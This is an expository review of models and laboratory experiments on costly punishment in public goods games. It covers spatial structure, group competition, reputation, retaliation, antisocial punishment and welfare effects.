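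Equal starting numbers matter because defection with or without punishment and contribution with punishment are all stable at every return below the group size. At a return of 5, a lone punisher among eight defectors would lose 1.44, while each defector would be fined only 0.31. Salahshour's model therefore shows that punishment can take over when a quarter of the population already punishes defectors, not that it can spread when rare.

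The reproduction rule also helps contributors. At the start, both funds impose the same fines on average, so defectors have higher average payoffs at any return below the group size. But the number of offspring rises exponentially with the payoff in a single group, so a very good result adds more offspring than a very bad one removes. A player who earns 0 in half of the groups and 4 in the other half leaves nearly four times as many offspring on average as a player who always earns 2. Contributors earn the most when chance puts many of them together, and the extra offspring from those groups can outweigh their lower average payoff. Under the usual replicator equation, which depends on average payoffs, they would start at a disadvantage.

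Salahshour also tried a version in which the fund returns its money to those who paid if there is nobody to punish. Punishment then evolved at lower values of ρ and did not require fines for failing to pay. But paying into the fund is no longer a sacrifice once everyone does it. When ρ is 5, each member of a group of punishers gets back 5 for a payment of 1, whether the group consists of contributors who pay to punish defectors or defectors who pay to punish contributors.

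## Whether random mixing itself is the obstacle

Many theorists think punishment fails in the basic game because random mixing removes something punishment needs. According to Salahshour's summary of earlier theory, punishment overcomes second-order free-riding where another mechanism already favours cooperation, such as fixed neighbours, competition between groups or reputation.

But the basic game also rules out repeated meetings and advance knowledge of who punishes. A model can allow either and still draw partners at random, so the failure of punishment in the basic game does not by itself show that random mixing is the cause.

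### Fixed neighbours

Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, placed players on a square grid. Each player belongs to five groups of five, one centred on the player and one on each of the four nearest neighbours. Players compare their total payoff from all five games with a neighbour's, and usually copy the neighbour if the neighbour's total is higher. Fines and costs follow the whole-group convention, so each punisher imposes a quarter of the full fine.

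Without punishment, cooperators on this grid survive at returns above 3.74, whereas in a well-mixed population they need more than 5. Helbing and colleagues hold that punishers make no significant difference to the well-mixed result. Hintze and Adami's simulations suggest that this is too pessimistic, since the return needed fell to about 4.15 with punishment, but cooperators still need a higher return in a well-mixed population than on the grid.

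The contrast is sharper with punishment. *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010), by the same researchers, set the return at 3.5 and both the fine and the cost of punishing at 0.6. Punishers took over the grid after starting as only a quarter of the players. In a very large well-mixed population with the same payoffs, punishers would have to outnumber defectors by three to one before they could spread.

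On the grid, defectors at first spread almost everywhere and leave only small islands of contributors. Cooperators and punishers earn the same inside an island without defectors, so their proportions change only by random drift. Because the islands are small, drift soon leaves only one type in each. Cooperators and punishers then rarely meet, and each type competes with the defectors separately.

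The payoffs show why this favours punishers. A single defector inside a block of cooperators earns 14 over five games, while each adjacent cooperator earns 11.1 and is almost certain to copy the defector if the two compare payoffs. Inside a block of punishers, the defector loses 3 in fines and earns 11. Each adjacent punisher shares only two games with the defector, loses 0.3 by punishing it and earns 10.8, so the defector has hardly any advantage. Defectors therefore spread into the cooperators' territory, and punishers take it from them. In a well-mixed population, the same fines would protect the cooperators too.

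Each new defector therefore lowers the ratio of punishers to cooperators under random mixing but raises it on the grid. Helbing and colleagues started one set of grid simulations with 60 per cent punishers, 40 per cent cooperators and no defectors. Without mutation, the shares barely changed over 10,000 rounds. With a mutation rate of one in a million, which produced two or three mutants per round among 2.56 million players, defectors spread into the cooperators' areas and punishers soon replaced both groups.

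Frequent mutation destroys this advantage because it scatters defectors through every cluster. In the example with a fine of 0.6, punishers remained dominant up to a mutation rate of about 0.1 per cent, but defectors took over most of the grid at 1 per cent or more. Traulsen and colleagues consider rates above 10 per cent reasonable for human behaviour. If they are right, fixed neighbours protect punishment less well among people who experiment with strategies than in populations that inherit them.

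The players do not have to live near each other, but each has to keep meeting the same few people. In *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* (2010), Helbing and colleagues rewired the grid at random, so that each player had four fixed partners but no local neighbourhood, and found similar results. Punishers could also displace cooperators in groups of up to 25. Helbing and colleagues would expect defection to return if groups grew until everyone interacted with everyone else.

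Fixed neighbours do less to help punishment get started. With a return of 3.5 and a fine and cost of 0.6, a lone punisher among defectors loses 4.5 over five games, while each adjacent defector gains 1.1. Punishers therefore need a cluster before they can spread. In the main simulations, which began with equal numbers of each strategy, many clusters arose by chance. Helbing and colleagues expect that punishers who arise by mutation would eventually form one too, but they left this for later work.

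The outcome also depends on who punishes. *Punish, but not too hard* includes a version in which the only punishers are defectors who fine other defectors. At a return of 3.8, these punishers could survive if fining others took little from their own payoffs, and in that case moderate fines helped cooperators. Heavy fines did not help cooperators, because the punishing defectors also fined each other and died out.

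### Competition between groups

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson proposed a different solution in *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003). They argued that competition between groups can preserve punishment even when it is too weak to preserve ordinary cooperation. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* sets out their model in full. Let x be the share of a group that contributes and y the share that punishes. The payoffs are:

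- cooperator: 1 + bx − c
- defector: 1 + bx − βy
- punisher: 1 + bx − c − γ(1 − x)

The standard values are b = 0.5, c = 0.2, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2. The fine and the cost of punishing are both stated for a whole group.

If nobody punishes, defectors earn 0.2 more than contributors, however many people contribute. Cooperators' advantage over punishers is 0.2 times the share who defect, so it shrinks as defectors become rare. In the model, people who intend to contribute fail to do so 2 per cent of the time, so in a group without deliberate defectors, cooperators earn only 0.004 more than punishers, a fiftieth of the defectors' advantage. A punisher who meets a cooperator then has about a 50.1 per cent chance of adopting the cooperator's strategy, while a contributor who meets a defector in a group without punishment has about a 54 per cent chance of switching to defection.

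Competition between groups has to make up for this small loss. In each period, each of the 128 groups has a 1.5 per cent chance of challenging another, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. A group's chance of winning is one half plus half the amount by which its share of contributors exceeds its rival's. A group made up entirely of contributors therefore always defeats a group of defectors, but a group with 90 per cent contributors defeats one with 80 per cent only 55 per cent of the time. Punishing does not affect the contest directly, but groups with many punishers keep more contributors and so win more often.

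In this model, punishers earn less than cooperators in their own group whenever anyone defects, and their strategy spreads only because their groups do. The simulations began with one group made up entirely of punishers and 127 groups of defectors, so the result shows that punishment can spread from one group to others. A lone punisher in a group of defectors would still do worse than everyone else.

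The solution also depends on limited mixing. Players normally compare themselves with someone from another group only 1 per cent of the time. Raising that rate reduced cooperation in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, because it made the groups more alike and so weakened the effect of competition between them. Lighter fines and more frequent mutation also reduced cooperation.

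The study's main addition was letting players stay out of the game for a fixed payoff. This increased cooperation in groups of 80 to 120 when the outside payoff was between 0.8 and 1, with the best result at 0.95. It did not help in groups of 20 to 60 at any outside payoff, and at 1.05 cooperation fell sharply. The study suggests that strategies spread more slowly in large groups, so differences between groups last longer.

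The payoffs help explain why an outside payoff just below 1 works best. Defectors in a group without contributors earn 1, so they have no reason to leave. If some members contribute and all contributors punish, defectors earn 1 − 0.3x, where x is the punishers' share of the group. This falls below an outside payoff of 0.95 once punishers exceed a sixth of the group. Defectors then leave, and the remaining punishers have fewer people to fine.

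At an outside payoff of 1.05, everyone in a group of defectors does better by leaving, as in the voluntary game of Hauert and colleagues. But contributors then earn more than people who stay out only if they make up more than half of the group. Mathew and Boyd had raised this difficulty about joint efforts that need many people.

### Reputation among strangers

Reputation can benefit punishers personally without changing whom they meet. Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, found that rewards, like punishment, lead to cooperation in simplified public goods games only if players have reputations. On his website, Hauert notes that, oddly, in the version with fixed neighbours, reputation improves cooperation by making players more willing to exploit others when they can get away with it.

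Players' willingness to defect against those who never punish breaks the tie between cooperators and punishers. Suppose everyone in a group of five contributes, at a return of 3, but each player has a 1 per cent chance of recognising a co-player who never punishes and defecting against that person. A cooperator normally receives 2.4 from the other four players' contributions and would lose an average of 0.024 per game, while a punisher would lose nothing. Punishers would have a small advantage when drift would otherwise replace them.

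In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (2004), Panchanathan and Boyd linked the public goods game to later exchanges of help. People who fail to contribute lose their good standing, and others then refuse to help them. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 0.5 and raises the recipient's by 1, someone who refuses to help a defector keeps 0.5, and the defector misses out on 1. A contributor who goes on helping defectors therefore saves nothing compared with one who refuses.

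James Fowler replied in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?* (2005) that second-order free-riding could return through people who contribute and accept help but give none. They would do better than those who help, so the system is safe only if refusing to help a deserving person also damages a reputation. Even then, it would be hard to start, because someone who follows the rule among defectors gives up a contribution and gets no help in return. The model is also more an alternative to costly punishment than an explanation of it, since those who impose the sanction save money by withholding help.

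Hilbe and Traulsen (2012), in *Emergence of responsible sanctions without second order free riders*, kept costly fines and showed how they can spread when rare. Most of their analysis concerns pairs, but they also studied a public goods game with randomly drawn groups. With probability λ, players know before contributing how all their co-players punish. Opportunists who have this information contribute if more group members punish defectors than punish contributors. Without it, some opportunists contribute and others defect.

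Opportunists who defect by default earn the same as other defectors as long as nobody punishes, so they can become common by drift. A lone punisher can then profit from the threat of a fine. If the co-players know about the threat, all of them contribute, and the punisher receives (n − 1)r/n. If they do not, all of them defect, and the punisher pays (n − 1)γ to fine them. Punishing therefore pays if

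λ > nγ/(r + nγ)

where γ is the cost per punisher and each contribution is 1. Hilbe and Traulsen used groups of five, a return of 3, a fine of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5. A punisher gains 2.4 if known and loses 2 if unknown, so λ must exceed 5/11, or about 45 per cent. In their simulations, punishment and cooperation failed to evolve at 30 per cent but did evolve at 60 per cent. With the lower punishment cost of 0.3 used by Hauert and colleagues, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

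The first successful punisher in this calculation is a defector who fines other defectors. A punisher who also contributed would lose another 0.4 per game and would need a λ of about 55 per cent in Hilbe and Traulsen's example. But once the first punishers have spread, contributing becomes profitable because it avoids their fines.

With the same return and cost, the threshold is higher in larger groups, reaching about 63 per cent in a group of ten. The formula also requires players to know about everyone in the group, so if they learned about each co-player independently, they would need to know a given person's habits about 82 per cent of the time in a group of five and 95 per cent in a group of ten. Hilbe and Traulsen therefore suggest that peer punishment works best in small groups and that large societies need central institutions.

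Punishment is fairly secure once established. Opportunists who contribute by default will defect against anyone they know to be a non-punisher, so cooperators who don't punish cannot replace punishers by drift alone. But unconditional contributors can replace the opportunists by drift, which removes this protection. Non-punishers can then spread, followed by defectors.

Hilbe and Traulsen calculated how often this happens in the two-player game with a population of 80, very rare mutations and strict copying. Just above the threshold for λ, contributors who punish made up the whole population about 90 per cent of the time. Punishment still prevailed when players knew reputations 30 per cent of the time and up to about 10 per cent of those reputations were wrong.

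In the model, players could also punish contributors, which had ruined cooperation in Rand and Nowak's anonymous game. Here such punishment has a drawback, because opportunists have no reason to contribute when they know someone will fine them for contributing.

### Groups that stay together

Punishers can also earn a return without reputations if they meet the same people again. *When Punishment Pays* (Roberts, 2013) describes groups that form at random and then play for several rounds. Defectors respond to fines by contributing until the net cost of their contributions equals what they have lost in fines, and then go back to defecting. A fine of β therefore buys β/(1 − r/n) contributions, each worth r/n to the punisher. Punishing pays if

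γ < β(r/n)/(1 − r/n)

where β and γ are per punisher. In a group of three with a return of 2, a fine of 3 and a cost of 1, one fine produces nine contributions worth 0.67 each. The punisher gets back 6 for every 1 spent.

In simulations that began with defectors who did not punish, punishers spread only when this condition held. Roberts tried nine combinations of returns and fines. Contribution rates were between 81 and 96 per cent in the six combinations that met the condition, and about 1 per cent or less in the other three. In a control where defectors ignored fines, there was almost no punishment. When groups played four rounds, 94 per cent of players contributed, compared with 12 per cent when groups met only once.

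Lasting groups thus allow punishment to spread when rare, but this result depends largely on the response rule. Every defector's strategy included that rule, so players could not evolve to ignore fines. In Hilbe and Traulsen's model, by contrast, responsiveness had to compete with unconditional defection.

The evidence that selection keeps punishers common is weaker. If one punisher is enough to make a defector contribute, others do better by leaving the punishing to that player, so theory predicts a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers. With a fine of 3 and a cost of 1, Roberts's formula gives punisher shares of 33, 67 and 83 per cent for returns of 1, 1.5 and 2. The simulated shares were 45, 42 and 51 per cent, which match the prediction only loosely. Mutation and drift probably account for part of the difference.

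Punishment can also be profitable for the punisher without benefiting the group. At a return of 1, contributions only move wealth between players, yet 96 per cent of Roberts's players contributed when the fine was three times the cost of imposing it.

### Fines within a system of mutual help

In Sasaki and Uchida's January 2026 model, partners also meet at random. The strategy that survived a modest fee is called integrated strong reciprocity. Its followers pass on any help they received in the previous round, and otherwise help people in good standing and fine the rest. Players keep their good standing only if they follow the whole rule, including the fines, and good standing ensures that other followers will help them.

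The model shows how fines interact with other sources of cooperation. Let z be the share of players who follow the rule, with defectors making up the rest. If help costs c and is worth b, and a fine of β costs γ, the rule-followers' payoff minus the defectors' payoff is

−(b − c + β + γ)z² + (b − 2c + β + 2γ)z − γ

With b = 3, c = 1, β = 1.5 and γ = 0.5, this is positive when z is between about 18 and 70 per cent. Rule-followers die out if they start below 18 per cent and settle at 70 per cent if they start above it. An unconditional helper in the mixture earns 1 less than everyone else, so it cannot invade.

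Without fines, the same reciprocators can spread among defectors from any starting share, but their share stops growing at 50 per cent. Fines therefore make cooperation harder to start but raise its final level. They also raise the average payoff in this example from 0.75 to about 1.13, even after players have paid for punishing and being punished. If players must also pay a fee to follow the rule, the mixture survives up to a fee of about 0.27, roughly a quarter of the cost of helping.

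Sasaki and Uchida studied only pairs and left public goods games for later research, so it is uncertain whether fines would have the same benefits when people share a common pot.

### What punishers need from each other

Random mixing by itself is not the obstacle. Hilbe and Traulsen's punishers can spread among randomly assigned strangers because enough of those strangers know what the punishers will do. García and Traulsen's visible funds also succeed in random groups, similarly because supporters affect what others contribute before anyone has to pay a fine. Punishment in the basic game lacks this effect, and it benefits non-punishers as much as punishers.

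| Addition | Random partners? | What returns to the punisher | Can punishment spread from rarity? | Is it stable against cooperators? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neighbours | No | Protection for nearby punishers | From a cluster, not from one player | Yes, if mutation is rare |
| Competition between groups | No | Nothing personally | From one group, not from one player | Yes, if groups stay distinct |
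| Reputation for punishing | Yes | Contributions from people who know of the threat | Yes, if enough people know | Mostly, though drift can undermine it |
| Repeated meetings | Only when groups form | Later contributions from people who were fined | Yes, if defectors respond | In a mixture with non-punishers |
| Integrated strong reciprocity | Yes | Help from others who follow the rule | No | Yes, in a mixture with defectors |

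## Experiments on punishment, contributions and welfare

A laboratory game lasts an hour or two, while the models follow strategies for thousands of generations. Players also bring habits they learned elsewhere. Experiments can therefore measure how much people punish, how others respond and what everyone earns, but they can't show whether cooperators who leave the punishing to others would eventually replace the punishers.

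In some experiments, the same people play together in every round (partner matching). In others, the experimenter reshuffles the groups before each round (stranger matching), which comes closest to a well-mixed population. *When Punishment Pays* points out that much of the evidence for punishment comes from groups that stay together, where punishers may profit from later contributions. Games between strangers are therefore more relevant to the theoretical dispute.

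Strangers in a laboratory may contribute because they know that others can fine them, whereas players in the basic model can't anticipate fines.

### Strangers who can fine each other

Most later studies copied the design in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000). Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In each round, every player received 20 units and chose how many to contribute. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 units to every member of the group, a synergy factor of 1.6. Players then saw what the others had contributed and could give each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point took away 10 per cent of the target's income from that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 unit, and all ten cost 30.

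A free-rider whose three partners contribute everything earns 44 units, while each partner earns 24. One punishment point takes 4.4 units from the free-rider. With contributions scaled to 1, the fine is 0.22 and costs the punisher 0.05, almost the same as Hintze and Adami's lighter fines. But players can punish harder by assigning more points. If each partner assigns one point, the free-rider loses 13.2 units, slightly more than the 12 gained by not contributing.

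*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) tabulates Fehr and Gächter's results for strangers. On average, strangers contributed 3.7 units without punishment and 11.5 with it. In the last round, the gap widened to about 2 units without punishment and 12 with it. Fehr and Gächter's 1999 working paper also reports that people punished free-riders more heavily the further they fell below the group's standard, whereas in most models every defector receives the same fine.

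These strangers could meet again, because each session had 24 people and any two of them shared a group 1.3 times on average in ten rounds. In a 2002 follow-up, the two economists arranged the groups so that nobody met the same person twice, and each unit spent on punishment took three from the person punished. Cooperation still flourished when people could punish and broke down when they could not. The economists concluded that negative emotions towards free-riders lead people to punish even when they gain nothing by it.

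Punishers might still hope to make free-riders contribute more in later rounds. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, tested this by hiding the fines until the end of the game, and people punished anyway. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that the amount of punishment did not differ significantly from that in the ordinary game.

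People thus pay to punish strangers even when they cannot expect a return. This is evidence against theories that assume everybody maximises their own income in every game. It doesn't refute the argument that punishment decays, because that argument is about which strategies spread when people copy those who earn more. The players in these experiments may have acquired their readiness to punish in families, workplaces and other lasting groups, where punishing can benefit the punisher.

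### What punishers pay and what they take away

In the models, the punishment cost γ does not affect how well a given number of punishers deters defection, because punishers fine every defector regardless of γ.

In *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, Egas and Riedl (2008) varied the cost of punishing and the size of the fine among strangers, using an unusually large pool of participants. Cooperation lasted only when the cost to the punisher was low and the fine for the target was high. People punished much less when the cost was high relative to the fine. Egas and Riedl could explain the effect on cooperation with a single variable, the amount of free-riding left unpunished.

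So a higher γ can weaken deterrence immediately, before anyone copies a more successful neighbour. The models leave this out, but it would matter less in several of them because the fine is large relative to its cost. The fine is 3.3 times its cost in the main example of Hauert and colleagues, and four times in Hintze and Adami's. Sigmund and colleagues set the two equal, as did Helbing and colleagues in one of their examples on a grid. Punishers in these last two models keep fining every defector, but Egas and Riedl's results suggest that people facing the same fine and cost would punish too little to maintain cooperation.

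Egas and Riedl also found that players earned least in the conditions where punishment maintained cooperation, because punishment reduced earnings by more than the additional contributions raised them. They therefore doubt that such punishment could maintain cooperation under natural selection that also acts on groups. Boyd and colleagues' model of competing groups avoids this difficulty because a group's chance of winning depends on how many members contribute. If richer groups won instead, heavy punishment could make a group less likely to win.

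### Why higher contributions can mean lower earnings

Suppose four of five players each contribute 1 and the fifth defects, with a synergy factor of 3. The group's total net gain is 8 per round, and it would rise to 10 if the defector started contributing. But if each of the four contributors imposes a fine of 1 at a cost of 0.3, the group's total payoff falls by 5.2. The reformed player must then contribute for three rounds before the group recovers this loss. If the game ends after only one such round, the group is 3.2 worse off than it would have been without punishment, even though contributions rose.

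Lighter fines would waste less. With Hintze and Adami's figures, each of the four contributors gives up 0.05 to fine the defector 0.2. This lowers the group's total payoff by only 1, and the total fine of 0.8 still exceeds the 0.4 that the defector saves by not contributing.

The same calculation applies to the strangers in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, whose contributions rose by 7.8 units on average. Each unit contributed gives the group a net gain of 0.6, so each player gained about 4.7 units per round before subtracting losses from punishment. At the resulting average income of about 27 units, one punishment point takes 2.7 units from the target and at least 1 from the punisher. About 1.3 points per player per round would therefore cancel the gain.

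Punishment can lower earnings in a short game but raise them in a long one, because a group may have to punish only at the start but can benefit from higher contributions for as long as it lasts. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared games of ten and fifty rounds. In the short game, as the magazine Reason reports, average earnings were lower with punishment than without. In the long game, they were lower at first but then rose rapidly, while earnings in groups that could not punish fell throughout. Players had learned that free-riding was risky, and the cost of punishing dropped almost to zero. In Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Gächter attributes the result to punishment working mostly as a threat that people rarely have to carry out.

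Earnings fell again in the fiftieth round. According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, some players tried free-riding and others punished freely, because there was no later round in which anyone could respond. Gächter regards this as an artefact of the fixed deadline, which real relationships seldom have.

Fifty rounds may be enough to recover the initial losses, but they are far too few to show the slow drift by which cooperators replace punishers in the models.

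### Retaliation

Most punishment experiments don't let punished players retaliate. Engelmann and Nikiforakis therefore questioned whether the long-run gains would persist in 30-round games that allowed retaliation and a wider range of punishment.

Nikiforakis had already studied retaliation in shorter games, in a 2004 experiment with 84 students that added a third stage to Fehr and Gächter's game. After learning who had punished them, players could pay to punish those people in return. Players' ID numbers changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation or carry a grudge into the next round. The table gives average contributions by strangers, out of 20 units. In the control session, players could punish but not retaliate.

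| Experiment | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, no retaliation | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | about 12 |
| Nikiforakis, control without retaliation | 6.9 | 10.4 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| Nikiforakis, with retaliation | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

The working paper gives an average contribution of 3.77 instead of 5.0 in the last row and concludes that punishment raised contributions by only 5 per cent. But its three equally large sessions averaged 6.80, 2.47 and 5.83, which makes 5.0 overall, a rise of about 40 per cent. Contributions rose in two sessions and fell in the other, where four people never contributed. Retaliation therefore seems to have cancelled much of the effect of punishment, but less than the paper states. Contributions still declined over time, as they did without punishment.

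Strangers retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments, usually with as many points as they had received. If one fine in four provokes an equal fine in return, the expected cost of punishing in the example of Hauert and colleagues rises from 0.3 to 0.55. The threat of retaliation can also deter punishment when nobody carries it out. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, the published version of the study, Nikiforakis (2008) reports that cooperators became less willing to punish free-riders. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

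People also fear retaliation outside the laboratory. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, observed how people reacted to strangers who broke social norms. People did not punish serious violations more than minor ones, whether by confronting the offender or by withholding help. They worried more about retaliation when the violation was more serious. In Fehr and Gächter's game, by contrast, the worst free-riders received the heaviest punishment and could not retaliate.

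Retaliation does not always destroy cooperation. Kamei and Putterman found that letting players punish others for punishing, or for failing to punish, can increase both cooperation and earnings under some conditions. Andrighetto and colleagues let players communicate in a game with retaliation where each player kept the same identifier. Players contributed and earned more when they could communicate, whether or not they could retaliate. Their comparison with earlier experiments did not show that retaliation reduced cooperation.

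### Punishment of contributors across societies

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial punishment across societies*, ran the same public goods game in 16 comparable participant pools around the world. People in some pools punished only low contributors, while people in others punished high contributors just as much. In some pools, this antisocial punishment removed the effect of punishment on cooperation, much as the models that include it predict. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

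The variation between societies supports Rand and Nowak's objection to models in which only defectors can be punished. It does not support assuming that all punishing strategies are equally likely to arise, since some participant pools hardly punished contributors. How much antisocial punishment a model should include depends on the people it describes.

Trust may be part of the explanation. In *Trust, Punishment, and Cooperation Across 18 Societies*, Balliet and Van Lange (2013) analysed earlier studies and found support for the hypothesis that punishment is more effective in high-trust societies, where people may expect others to contribute and to punish for the common good. The opposing hypothesis was that punishment matters more in low-trust societies, where people may expect others to contribute only under threat.

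### Fourteen features of the game at once

Experiments are hard to compare when they differ in group size, length, fines, participants and procedure. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game at once under a common procedure, and compared games with and without punishment that were otherwise the same. The 7,100 online participants made 147,618 decisions in 360 experimental conditions. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds. Some could chat, some could reward each other and some could see what the others earned.

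The experiments ran in two waves. The first was a search for patterns across 320 conditions, with one game planned for each. The second tested those patterns in 20 new settings, each played 8 to 12 times both with and without punishment.

Alsobay and colleagues compared earnings across such different games on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. The score can fall below 0 if players punish without contributing, and exceed 1 if they reward each other.

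| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
| Earnings score, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Earnings score, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised average contributions by 7 or 8 percentage points but lowered average earnings, though the loss in the second wave was small enough to be due to chance. If we ignore rewards, contributions of 80 per cent would give a score of about 0.80, so punishment in the first wave lowered the score by roughly 0.17, more than twice the gain from the additional contributions.

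These players had less to gain from punishment than Fehr and Gächter's strangers, who gave less than a fifth of their money when nobody could punish. When people already contribute about three-quarters of their money, there is little free-riding left to prevent, but players can still spend money on fines.

The effect of punishment on earnings varied widely around these averages. In the first wave, punishment cut earnings by 44 per cent in one cluster of similar games (from 0.78 to 0.44) and raised them by 43 per cent in another (from 0.56 to 0.80). In the second wave, the effects in individual settings ranged from a loss of 44 per cent to a gain of 29 per cent. These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, because each comes from a limited number of games. The researchers estimate that only 34 to 37 per cent of the variation in the measured effects comes from real differences between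 settings, and that the rest is sampling error.

### What predicted the effect on earnings

Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models on the first wave to predict how efficient groups with punishment would be in the second. The models used the 14 features and the result of the same game without punishment. The researchers tested how much a feature mattered by shuffling its values and measuring how much worse their best model's predictions became.

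| Feature | Increase in prediction error | Effect when players can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Chat between players | 60% | Higher earnings |
| Money starts in the pot and players withdraw it | 18% | Higher earnings if they can contribute any amount, lower if they must give all or nothing |
| More rounds | 11.5% | Higher earnings only if players can chat |
| Rewards | 4.6% | Higher earnings |
| Size of the fine relative to its cost | Close to zero | No clear effect |

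Chat was more than three times as important as any other feature. It may help because players can agree on what everyone should contribute and who deserves punishment, which would reduce arbitrary fines and retaliation. The experiment did not test this. One group of 15 used the chat to organise a ring in which everybody spent all their money rewarding each other. They earned so much more than players could by contributing fully that the researchers excluded the game from the analysis.

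The result for long games is hard to reconcile with Gächter, Renner and Sefton's finding that longer play made punishment profitable in a standard game. But their long game lasted 50 rounds, while the longest here lasted 30. Alsobay and colleagues also found that longer games helped less when players could see each other's earnings. They suggest that people may lose the will to punish when they see free-riders and non-punishers earning more, or may fear retaliation.

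The finding about fines also seems to contradict Egas and Riedl, who found the ratio of cost to fine decisive. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. In Egas and Riedl's experiment, cheap and severe punishment maintained cooperation but also produced the lowest earnings. If stronger fines raise contributions but also destroy more money, the two effects can largely cancel out in a prediction of earnings. Alsobay and colleagues also say that their model may have picked up accidental patterns in the first wave.

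Their best model explained 53 per cent of the variation in the 20 new settings, relative to a baseline that always predicted the average from the first wave. The pooled forecasts of 53 academics explained 2 per cent and those of 500 laypeople explained 5 per cent, and no individual forecaster did better than the model. The model's estimated advantage over the academics was uncertain because there were only 20 settings to predict. Even so, the academics' poor forecasts suggest that they did not know how the many factors that influence punishment combine.

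The study, *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, appeared in *Science* in April 2026. In announcing it, Rand (2026) described the question as when punishment works, rather than whether it does. His co-author Abdullah Almaatouq warned in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) that these games are far removed from matters such as vaccination or recycling. Most participants also came from the United States, Britain and Canada, so the study could not measure differences between societies. Otto (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that cultural background explains most of the variation between countries, but Alsobay and colleagues cite recent evidence that the design of an experiment may matter more than who takes part.

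The experiment's main limitation as evidence about random mixing is that groups stayed together for the whole game. It also included rewards and chat, its most important feature, and the basic model has neither. The experiment therefore provides better evidence about lasting groups that can talk than about anonymous strangers.

It also does not test Hintze and Adami's claim about high returns. Players in these games got back at most 70 per cent of what they contributed, equivalent to a synergy factor of 3.5 in a group of five. In Hintze and Adami's main simulations, cooperation took over only when the synergy factor reached about 4.15. Within the range tested, a larger return on each contribution made punishment somewhat more beneficial, but the effect was too small to improve the predictions much.

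## Experiments on who pays for punishment

Most of the theoretical dispute depends on who bears the cost of punishing, which average contributions and earnings do not show. Other experiments recorded who punished and who left it to others, and some let people choose between systems that divide the cost differently.

### Free-riders who punish

In the basic model only contributors punish. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) tested whether people who are more willing to contribute are also more willing to punish. They first asked 184 students in Nottingham how much they would give for each possible average contribution by their three partners. About 49 per cent gave more when others gave more (conditional contributors), and 27 per cent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. The rest fitted neither pattern, and the researchers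 left them out of the analysis. Everyone then joined a new group of four and played once, with or without punishment.

Without punishment, free-riders contributed 1.9 of their 20 units on average and conditional contributors 7.4. When others could punish them, free-riders contributed almost as much as conditional contributors and punished about as often. Among the 46 players who met someone who had contributed less than they had, 57 per cent of free-riders and 44 per cent of conditional contributors paid to punish. With so few players, the difference could easily be due to chance.

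A second experiment with 272 students gave similar results. When each unit spent on punishment took three from the target, 71 per cent of free-riders and 60 per cent of conditional contributors punished. When it took only one, 39 per cent of free-riders and 29 per cent of conditional contributors did. Punishing at that rate cannot narrow the gap in earnings, so those who still punished were not simply trying to catch up with their targets.

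The comparison includes only free-riders who had contributed something, because those who gave nothing could not meet a lower contributor. These players had given in to the threat of a fine and then fined people who had not. They resemble Hilbe and Traulsen's opportunists, who contribute when they know that someone will punish them. The results support Hintze and Adami's decision to let contributing and punishing evolve separately, and weaken the case for models in which only committed contributors punish. Second-order free-riding was still common. In the first experiment, more than half of the conditional contributors who met a lower contributor did not punish.

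### Punishing together

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model of coordinated punishment assumes that people punish only if enough others are willing to. Molleman, Kölle and colleagues (2019), in *People prefer coordinated punishment in cooperative interactions*, tested whether people do this, using 2,004 online participants in groups of three. Each player could keep 5 units or give them up to provide 2 units to every member of the group. Two of the three could then each pay 1 unit to take 3 from the third. Each of these two stated whether they would punish if the other did, and whether they would if the other did not.

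Of the 1,336 potential punishers, 79 per cent did not punish, whether or not the other did. Among the 282 who punished in at least one of these cases, 47.5 per cent punished only if the other did, 26 per cent punished regardless, and 27 per cent punished only if the other did not. A repeat with 2,316 new participants confirmed the pattern. People who punish thus often prefer to do so alongside someone else, but those who punished only if the other did were only a tenth of all potential punishers in the first experiment.

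This supports the assumption about preferences in Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model, but it does not explain who acts first. If two people each wait for the other to act, neither punishes, which is why that model includes a costly signal. When contributors faced a defector and did not know what the other potential punisher would do, only 24 per cent punished. If both potential punishers punished at that rate, the defector would expect to lose 1.44 units, about half of the 3 units gained by defecting.

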